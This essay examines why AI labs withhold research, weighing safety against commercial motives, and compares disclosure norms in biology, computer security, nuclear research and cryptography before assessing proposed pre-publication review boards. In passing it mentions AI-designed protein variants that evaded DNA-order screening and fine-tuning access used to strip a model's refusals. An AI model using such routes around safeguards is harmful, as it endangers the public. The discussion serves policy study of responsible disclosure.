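Even before the large language models, individual researchers did not want to share everything equally. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three items, drawn at random from a list of seven, on a six-point scale from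 "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

Among respondents, 84% chose the top of the scale for sharing a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% did for the trained model. Results and detailed methods also scored high. Support was weaker for code and training data, which respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not obliged to share. Most (59%) also wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of publishing beforehand.

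Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between researchers at universities and those at companies. This suggests that companies later became more secretive because of management decisions, not because their scientists started out with different values. However, the evidence is thin. Academics were more likely than company staff to reply, and the survey sampled people who publish, so it would have missed anyone whose employer already forbade publishing. The survey also dates from 2019, before GPT-3, so respondents who thought about a "trained model" were probably imagining something far weaker and cheaper than the models labs withhold today.

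### Danger and value as reasons for silence

A finding can be dangerous to publish or commercially valuable, and is often both. When a lab doesn't publish, outsiders can't tell whether it is worried about misuse or guarding its lead. A lab may also have practical reasons for not publishing, such as code that depends so heavily on internal software that preparing it for outsiders would take months.

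When OpenAI left details out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023, it cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change as models became more powerful. OpenAI also said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

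His unusually frank answer makes the safety reason look secondary in the best-known case of non-disclosure, but it doesn't show that the reason was false. A recipe for GPT-4 would have helped careless developers as well as Google, and some sections of the report might have deserved different treatment from others. For instance, a competitor could use the model's size to estimate roughly how much to spend, while a criminal would learn almost nothing from it.

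In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic mainly cited safety, writing that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It added that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. That choice is better evidence of motive than the essay because waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and captured the public's attention.

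By 2026 Anthropic was holding back much less of what its models could do. Sherwood News reported that in June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, only to trusted partners for testing. In November it released the proof of VP ≠ VNP. It is unclear how far the 2023 wording still governs what Anthropic's researchers may publish, but the reasoning behind it has become harder to apply. Impressive products encourage imitators, as GPT-3 did, so a lab that hides its methods but sells the results keeps the commercial benefit of secrecy but loses part of the safety benefit. The restriction on Mythos 5 fits the safety motive better, since it limited who could use a capability that Anthropic had described as dangerous.

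### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2019 Google said it generally sought to share its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, who quote the list, the factors it listed were the risk and scale of benefit against downside, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for mitigation, but not competition.

On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* described a very different policy at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven of its current and former research scientists. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had toughened its vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting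 out the transformer papers for general use now." Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini model look worse than others.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked publication of research on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile", and Sherwood News names OpenAI's models as a target of such research. The claim is notable because Google researchers had earlier published the ChatGPT fault.

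*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind defended the changes, telling the newspaper that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. ITdaily adds that the company acknowledged a change in policy but said it still shared a lot of research. A person close to DeepMind directly contradicted the claim about blocked papers, saying that the company did not block papers about security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. *Shifting Tides*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, also covers this policy.

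The scientists were anonymous, and someone whose paper has been refused may not be the best judge of why. Still, the company conceded the main point by replying that competition is a legitimate consideration. A six-month delay for a finding that rivals could use is ordinary business practice, but a ban on results that make a rival look good is harder to defend, and no safety argument supports it. Publishing a test result in which Gemini did worse than another model would not help anyone build a weapon, and it could help a customer choose a more reliable product.

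The rules also made some staff unhappy. One called not being allowed to publish "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that for some it was a direct reason to leave. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recounts that big technology companies had spent a decade attracting academics with the promise that they could go on publishing. Secrecy therefore makes recruitment harder. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose start-up Iris.ai builds AI for scientists and would benefit from free research, was worried about the effect on people outside DeepMind. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she said it was hard to imagine a project like AlphaFold being released so readily under the new rules.

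Her prediction has proved only partly correct. In September 2026, Google DeepMind announced two large scientific projects, AlphaGenome Atlas, a map of the predicted effects of every possible single-letter change in human DNA, and WeatherNext 3, a global weather model. The embargo covered generative AI, and scientific work like this was never its main target. But fewer people may now be doing such work. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold papers had moved to other work in the previous year, some of them to Gemini, and that almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

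The leadership also changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a lab under pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and quotes a Google spokesperson's assurance that the lab would keep its research autonomy. Nolan doesn't mention the publication rules. Nothing in her account or in reports of the other changes suggests that Google has lifted the embargo, and the pressure to protect strategic work has if anything grown. In November, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported frustration in the London office over legally binding limits on what employees may say.

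### Counting papers from AI companies

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, has tried to measure how much research AI start-ups publish. In 2015 he was among the first to point out that Theranos, a blood-testing company that later proved fraudulent, had published almost no peer-reviewed research. In July 2026 he and his colleagues posted a similar study of AI start-ups on bioRxiv, a free archive for papers not yet peer reviewed. A Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026), gives the main results.

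The team looked at all 317 AI companies that had been privately owned and worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. It counted papers whose first or corresponding author was from one of these companies, meaning that the company had contributed substantially. It found 2,077 publications, including 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025.

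The papers came from very few companies. The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria.

Ioannidis asks how else anyone could tell whether these companies' claims are true and reproducible. That is a fair question to ask of a start-up that says it will transform drug discovery. But the count has several weaknesses as a measure of secrecy, the biggest being that it leaves out blog posts and technical reports on company websites. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says many AI firms prefer these because peer review can take months or years. He thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify its work and build on it.

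A paper can also disclose very little. OpenAI posted the GPT-4 report as a preprint, so a count of preprints would treat it as a sign of openness, although readers complained that it was not open. Some of the 317 companies may have had nothing to publish because they sell products built on other companies' models. The sample also leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded and among the largest publishers in the field. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that addressed disclosure more directly and also found that the industry was withholding key information.

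The experts quoted by 许 mostly gave commercial explanations that had nothing to do with danger. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said the transformer paper had become a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology and nobody pays Google for them. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that research can speed up the development of harmful models whether a company publishes it or keeps it secret, a point the count cannot settle.

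### How to tell the motives apart

When a lab withholds a finding that is both dangerous and commercially valuable, outsiders can't tell from that decision whether the motive was caution or commercial secrecy. Findings where the two motives lead to different decisions are more informative.

| Finding | A lab concerned about danger | A lab protecting its business |
|---|---|---|
| A much cheaper way to train powerful models | Withholds it | Withholds it |
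| A test on which its model does worse than a rival's | Publishes it | Withholds it |
| A flaw in its own model that it has already fixed | Publishes it | Prefers to withhold it |
| A harmless trick that makes its product nicer to use | Publishes it | Withholds it |
| A dangerous technique with no commercial use | Withholds it | Publishes it if that brings prestige |

OpenAI's silence about how it trained GPT-4 belongs in the first row. The former DeepMind researchers' complaints about unflattering comparisons belong in the second, which is why they are more damaging than the embargo.

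On Strevens's model, even a purely selfish lab would publish its safety research and withhold the rest, because most safety findings don't affect who wins. How a lab handles safety results that are bad for business is therefore better evidence of its good faith. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It had promised at an international summit the year before to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Concern about misuse cannot explain why the public got the model before the safety information, but commercial haste or poor organisation can.

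Another test is whether the lab tells anyone about the method in confidence. A lab that believes a method is dangerous has reason to warn the government, or a competitor that is about to discover the same thing, while a lab that only wants to keep its lead would be very unlikely to tell that competitor. The length of a delay reveals less, because a lab might choose a fixed six months either to keep a head start or to give others time to prepare. It would help to know what the lab expects to happen in those months, and whether it shortens the delay when the danger turns out to be small.

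Outsiders could apply these tests more easily if labs recorded their reasons when they made each decision. The record might include who made the decision, what harm they feared and when the decision would be reviewed. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes for publication decisions partly so that labs cannot use misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". A lab could still cite safety for every paper it wanted to withhold, so somebody independent would need to compare the reasons with the papers. AI researchers might accept a scientific association in this role. Those surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave non-governmental scientific bodies an average of more than 2 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and placed only moderate trust in most Western technology companies.

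Even a complete record of a decision to withhold a paper would not always show whether the reason was caution or commercial interest, because people have mixed motives and tend to believe what suits them. For example, a manager who would lose money if the paper were published has a reason to believe that publishing it is dangerous.

A lab's motive for withholding a dangerous finding affects what it does afterwards. At first, a greedy lab keeps the finding from criminals just as well as a cautious one. But a cautious lab would use the time to develop a defence, warn the people at risk and publish once it was safe, while a greedy one has no reason to do any of this and may use the finding in its next product. The advice of Wasil and colleagues therefore depends, as they admit, on labs being responsible. A greedy lab could set up their review board, fill in their questionnaire and hold back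 its papers until a rival published, all to protect its lead.

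## How biology, computer security, nuclear research and cryptography handle dangerous findings

Researchers in other fields were deciding whether to publish dangerous findings long before AI labs had to. Wasil and colleagues drew on three such fields but left out cryptography, which Crootof (2019) had pointed AI researchers to in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. The rules in each field depended on an advantage specific to that field, such as control over research money or a company that could fix the problem, and AI labs don't always have an equivalent.

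### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu might pass between people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. That autumn, the NIH's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel the government set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks, reviewed the manuscripts.

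In December the biosecurity board recommended leaving the experimental details out of the mutant-flu studies. According to Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board feared that terrorists might use the details and that more laboratories would start working on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. The board could only advise, and Wasil and colleagues note that in an earlier case scientists had said they would have published even against its advice.

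This time both journals agreed in principle to cut the details. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, they did so on the condition that the government create a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. No such system existed when the papers came out. On December 30 the World Health Organization also warned that the research could undermine an agreement from earlier that year, under which countries share flu viruses and receive benefits such as vaccines in return.

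On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than 30 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they later extended. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva recommended publishing both papers in full. On March 29, the US government issued a new policy on research with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. FAS (2012) reported that officials could classify such research or stop funding it if milder measures were inadequate.

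The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, and reversed its advice. It backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review, according to NSABB (2012). In CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Kawaoka said one reason was that his team had been able to explain that a key protein in viruses already circulating needed very few mutations to support airborne spread in ferrets. That made the work more useful to people watching for a pandemic. The new policy also influenced Paul Keim, the board's chair, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

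In April the NIH director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's new advice. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted one later that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22. The pause on experiments ended in January 2013.

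The *Science* paper appeared seven months before the pause ended, not after it as Wasil and colleagues write. The mistake affects what labs can learn from the case, because the review credits the board and the pause together with allowing time for new safety standards. The pause delayed further experiments by a year, but the board's request delayed the papers by about six months at most, and anyone could read the methods for the rest of the pause.

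The board had influence because the government had paid for the research and because two prestigious journals were willing to wait. Neither condition holds for a large AI company, which pays for its own research and can publish on its own website. The pause may be more relevant, since it needed only the agreement of a few dozen specialists, and there are even fewer leading AI labs. But the flu researchers were not selling competing products, so each could stop for a year without losing customers to the others.

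Readers of the flu papers still needed a laboratory, virus samples and years of training, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product. The biological precedent is therefore more relevant to publishing AI papers than to releasing weights.

### Giving the missing part to people who need it

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. Existing antitoxins did not seem to stop it. Barash and Arnon left its genetic sequence out of their first paper because someone might use it to make the toxin. Wasil and colleagues write that the two meanwhile gave the sequence to colleagues so that work on an antitoxin could begin. The flu journals had wanted the same kind of arrangement.

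Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The danger was smaller than the authors had feared, though they could not have known this when they published. Withholding the sequence also kept most other scientists from checking for themselves how new the toxin was. But the secrecy had a clear purpose, and the authors would have much less reason to continue it once doctors had a treatment.

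Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes. In October 2025, *Science* published a study in which Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, working mainly at Microsoft, tested whether AI could get round this check. They used protein-design tools to rewrite 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants with different sequences but similar predicted shapes. Some of the screening programs missed many of the variants.

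The team warned the makers of the screening software before publishing and spent months helping them improve it. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the number that would be harmful is unknown. They published their main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who applicants are and why they want the material.

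Both cases had a small, identifiable group of defenders. Antitoxin researchers could use the toxin's sequence, and a handful of software makers could repair the screening. An AI lab can copy this approach when a dangerous capability has to pass through a similar bottleneck, but some capabilities, for example voice cloning, don't have one.

The DNA bottleneck also works only if customers use companies that screen their orders. American screening guidance was voluntary when the Wasil review came out. A notice that NIH released in November 2026 gives recipients of federal funding until July 13, 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. Three months after that deadline, the same rule applies to machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

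### American oversight of dangerous biology in 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, replaced the rules that had followed the bird flu case. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by changing a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment. The 2011 ferret experiments would very likely meet this definition.

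If a project might have such a result but does not clearly fall under the ban, a new independent body has to review it before the government can fund it. The body should normally finish within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work does not fall under the rules.

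These are much stronger powers than the NSABB had in 2011, but they mostly apply before an experiment begins. On publication, the policy only suggests that editors "could consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, states that the government does not mean to impede publishing. Whittlestone and Ovadya had suggested that AI researchers also assess risks at the start of a project, but acknowledged that this is difficult when the research produces general capabilities with many possible uses.

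The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research places few limits on AI. Purely computational research is exempt, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The rules apply once someone proposes to make such an agent with federal money. An AI company that pays for its own computational work is therefore outside the ban, though officials have promised to explore ways of covering privately funded research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will also set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

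The rules are still taking effect. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date, but institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review panels. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the rules' broad categories could hold back research on infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

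The NSABB seems to have declined and may no longer be active. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024. The board's charter, filed in April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The board's last listed task was to advise on AI models in biology, including when to release them and when to offer only structured access, but NIH lists no resulting report. AI labs got the idea of the expert review board from biology, but the best-known board in that field had little power.

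### Fixing the flaw before telling the public

Computer security researchers have a more settled routine, called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular photo program lets an attacker take over the phone on which it runs. She and the company would usually proceed as follows:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the company. If she gets no reply, or if many companies use the same code, she can ask a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
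2. The company reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides settle on a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days from its first attempt to contact the company, while Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90.
4. The company writes and tests a fix, known as a patch, and anyone else who uses the faulty code does the same.
5. The company releases the patch, and the researcher publishes her findings on the same day or soon afterwards.
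6. Users install the patch. This is urgent, because attackers can now study it to work out what was wrong.

This system usually needs no official to enforce it, because the company knows the researcher will publish when the deadline passes and so has a strong reason to finish the patch. The NSABB had no similar leverage over the flu researchers, because it wanted them to say less and had nothing to threaten them with. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity can still keep organisations quiet about their own weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2015 American law that gave companies legal immunity for sharing information about cyber threats but did not remove all the companies' concerns.

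While a patch is being prepared, everyone who knows about the flaw needs to know whom they may tell, so security teams label information about it using the Traffic Light Protocol. The international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the protocol and released version 2.0 in August 2022. The review uses the older name "white" for the level now called "clear".

| Label | Who may receive the information |
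|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know; the variant "amber+strict" excludes clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are not legally binding, but they work because the same teams deal with each other repeatedly, and someone who leaks a red message may not receive another. AI labs could easily adopt them, since there are few labs and their staff often know one another. But a lab can make money from some of what its rivals tell it. When a security team is told of a flaw in confidence, it can protect its systems without passing anything on, whereas a lab told of a cheaper training method will be tempted to use it.

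Coordinated disclosure also depends on having something to patch. It transfers fairly well to a trick that gets past one model's safeguards, because the developer can change those safeguards. With a general capability, such as writing messages that persuade people to hand over their passwords, there is no code to fix, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted. There is also no single company to notify. A lab can make its own model refuse such requests, but this will not affect other labs whose models learn the same capability.

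Sometimes defenders can use the capability before attackers do. If a model found 2,000 flaws in widely used software and the maintainers could repair 50 a week, they would need 40 weeks to fix them all. If the lab released the model after 90 days, the maintainers would have fixed about 640, and attackers could use it to find the rest. A sensible delay depends on how fast the maintainers can make repairs, and a standard deadline designed for one flaw at a time would be far too short in this case.

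Other capabilities have no equivalent fix. Crootof's questions for researchers include whether there will be time to respond and whether anyone can limit or reverse the harm. A lab that delays publication should therefore be able to say what defence it is waiting for and who is building it.

### Secret from birth

Nuclear research had the strictest rule of the four fields. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which dates from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about producing and using nuclear materials was secret even if no official had classified it. A 1954 reform let private companies do nuclear research and obtain patents if they had a licence, which required a security clearance. The government could prosecute people who revealed this secret information.

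The best-known test of nuclear secrecy came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had put the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government persuaded a judge to block the article, but dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the government could keep secret what a private citizen had worked out himself.

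The rule was easiest to apply in 1946, when the government had just built the bomb in a secret programme and controlled most of the relevant knowledge. Bomb makers also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can look for. Companies and universities in many countries have developed AI in public, and its basic methods are in textbooks. The United States could classify a new training method discovered by one of its labs, but this would not stop a Chinese lab from finding and publishing the same method.

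Export controls, another tool of nuclear policy, share this weakness when they apply to information. Wasil and colleagues cite the Liberator, a plastic handgun whose design files appeared online in 2013. People can copy such files many times before anyone takes them down. Export rules also generally exempt basic science and anything already in the public domain. According to the review, a company can therefore escape the controls by publishing, which could encourage it to release the very information they are meant to contain. The Dutch government avoided this problem in the bird flu case by refusing to treat Fouchier's paper as basic science.

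### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Countries that already had the weapons promised to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that members are not diverting material to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty despite their rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

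Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar exchange for AI. Outsiders might accept limits on dangerous material, such as model weights, if leading labs promised to share what was clearly safe. For example, labs could let safety researchers send prompts to a model or fine-tune it. This suggestion is useful because it would give those denied the weights, such as a university, a guaranteed right to test the model instead.

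According to the review, the exchange works only if everyone can tell safe uses from harmful ones. Even nuclear technology met this condition only partly. India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules.

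The distinction is harder still to draw for AI. In the review's example, a safety researcher can fine-tune a model to study its weaknesses, but someone else can use the same access to train away its refusal to help with crimes. Fine-tuning access is therefore safe only for certain users or under close supervision. Compliance is also harder to check. A nuclear inspector can measure a country's uranium, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so it would be difficult to show that a lab or a visiting researcher had kept a promise not to share anything.

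### Sending cryptography papers to the NSA

Cryptography comes closest to a working model of voluntary pre-publication review, so it is odd that Wasil and colleagues omit it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When academics began inventing strong codes in the 1970s, the NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the NSA and the academics settled their dispute.

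In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society IEEE, warning that speakers on cryptography at a coming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had been trying to suppress research. The symposium went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that universities would support the presenters if there was legal trouble. The government took no action.

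The following year, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After protests, it withdrew the order within months. In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented the widely used RSA code with Adi Shamir, and suggested that they contact the agency about funding instead. The National Science Foundation funded both proposals anyway, but made Adleman agree to let it review any results that might need to be secret and to wait up to 60 days for its answer. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the computer scientist Landau compared the agency's new role with the controls that physicists had faced since Los Alamos.

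A group of nine mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and others, including the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not seen the secret evidence and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

The group recommended a scheme in which authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any requested change or delay as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or do what the agency asked. Davida cast the group's only vote against the plan, partly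 because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. That is encouraging, but it covers only a short period and only the papers that authors chose to send it. The NSA was particularly worried about missing a "blockbuster" paper and about reviewing papers that journals were already considering.

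A case in 1989 justified that second worry. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. By then other people had copies, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. A voluntary review has to happen before a paper circulates, because afterwards anyone with a copy can publish it.

The 1980s scheme could also have done harm if the NSA had asked for more secrecy. Wallerstein pointed out that businesses would need strong codes to protect their electronic records, so too much secrecy in cryptography could damage national security. Public cryptography research now helps protect online payments and private messages, and a reviewer who had considered only the NSA's need to read foreign messages would have undervalued it.

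Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the work as well as they did, and few of their papers caused problems. AI is far larger. One conference, NeurIPS, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, too many for any agency to examine closely.

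A scheme limited to the most sensitive papers from a few leading labs would be closer in size to the original. It would need government reviewers who understood the work, though the labs know most about their own methods. The labs would also have to trust the reviewers not to pass commercial secrets to rivals, which worried professors less because they were about to publish anyway. The appeals committee would be worth copying because most of its members came from outside the agency that wanted secrecy.

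## Review boards and questionnaires before publication

Wasil and colleagues propose that each lab set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board to advise on publishing papers and sharing models. Researchers would first fill in a questionnaire about the possible consequences. The lab's own staff would do the checking, whereas the cryptographers of the 1980s sent their papers to a government agency.

### How the board would work

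The board would have at least one member from each of three teams that the leading labs already had in 2023. The technical safety team tries to make models behave as their developers intend, the governance team studies the long-term effects of AI on society, and the security team guards against theft and attack. A paper would go through these steps:

1. The authors send a draft to the board.
2. Members read the abstract and skim the relevant sections. If the paper is clearly harmless, they exempt it.
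3. Otherwise, they read the whole paper and consider the short-term and long-term effects of publishing it, including the effects on safety research and on the company.
4. They write a report advising the lab's leaders to publish the paper, withhold it or publish it with changes, for example without some details of the training.
5. They discuss the report with the leaders, who then decide.

Wasil and colleagues do not specify the time limit but give two weeks as an example. A lab that already has an approval process could add the safety staff to it. Wasil and colleagues also list seven questions a lab has to settle when designing a board.

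| Design question | Answer from Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What does the board review? | The most important decisions about sharing information, whether they concern papers, models, products or strategy documents |
| Does it decide or only advise? | Each lab can choose |
| When do researchers contact it? | Early, while planning a project and especially before a large training run |
| Does it cover one lab or the whole industry? | One lab for now, perhaps an outside organisation later |
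| Who sits on it? | Staff from the three teams, with the means to bring in outsiders |
| How does it reach its conclusions? | By weighing catastrophic risk and the company's interests, with the help of the questionnaire |
| What keeps it from becoming a formality? | Visible support from the lab's leaders, open discussion of disagreements and a way for members to give feedback |

Early contact with the review board may matter more than anything else in the table. Once a team has spent a year on a project, a recommendation to withhold it is hard to follow, and dozens of colleagues may already know the result. Wasil and colleagues note that since 2021, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence has required ethics approval before the projects it funds can start. A lab's board that heard about a project at that stage could suggest a safer version of the experiment.

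Keeping the board inside one lab limits what it can achieve. In the earlier case, 20 labs make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it. If one lab sets up a board that never makes this mistake, the chance that at least one lab publishes falls only from 64% to 62%, because the other 19 decide as before. If all 20 labs had boards that cut the error to 1%, the chance would fall to 18%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on other labs doing the same, but Wasil and colleagues leave an industry-wide board for later.

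### Whether a few people could do the work

Wasil and colleagues expected a board to give full reviews to between 3 and 10 decisions, presumably each year, counting both papers and models. They were responding to the objection that a board would be overwhelmed. They reasoned that many of the 18 publications OpenAI's website listed for 2022 were irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and that DeepMind published more papers but only a small fraction were relevant.

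The estimate is partly circular. Wasil and colleagues reassure readers that board members can choose how many decisions to review in full. A board that stops at ten will therefore do ten full reviews whether the lab has made ten dangerous findings or a hundred.

The proposal also dates from a time when people did nearly all the research. Models have since proved VP ≠ VNP. If AI multiplied a lab's output by ten, the lab would go from 18 papers and 10 full reviews a year to 180 papers and 100 full reviews. If three members each spent 15 minutes on every first check, the checks would grow from about 14 hours a year to 135, which is still manageable. But if each full review took each of them two days, full reviews would grow from 60 working days a year to 600. That is nearly three full-time jobs, and the volunteers in the proposal already have other work.

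More papers also mean more mistakes in the first check. If members wrongly exempt one dangerous paper in 20, they will miss one every two years at ten dangerous papers a year, and five a year at a hundred. An abstract is a weak basis for this decision because researchers write it to advertise their main result, and a dangerous detail may be in an appendix.

The figure of 3 to 10 is no longer a safe guide to staffing. Labs may not publish ten times as many papers, since some, such as Google DeepMind, have become more secretive, but the proposed board would also review models and products, and secrecy about methods does not reduce the number of those. A lab could still use the design if it employed full-time reviewers and reviewed a random sample of the exempted papers to see what the first check missed.

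### Advice or a veto

Wasil and colleagues let each lab choose whether its board advises or decides, and that choice largely determines how useful the board is. An advisory board can alert leaders to a danger they had overlooked, but like the US biosecurity board, it cannot stop people who understand the danger and want to publish anyway. A board with a veto can stop them, but its members may also block useful work and will not have to answer for the lost revenue.

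A lab that gives its board a veto also needs a voting rule. Suppose the board has three members who err independently. Each has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper and a 30% chance of failing to object to a dangerous one.

| Objections needed to block a paper | Harmless papers blocked | Dangerous papers let through |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 3% |
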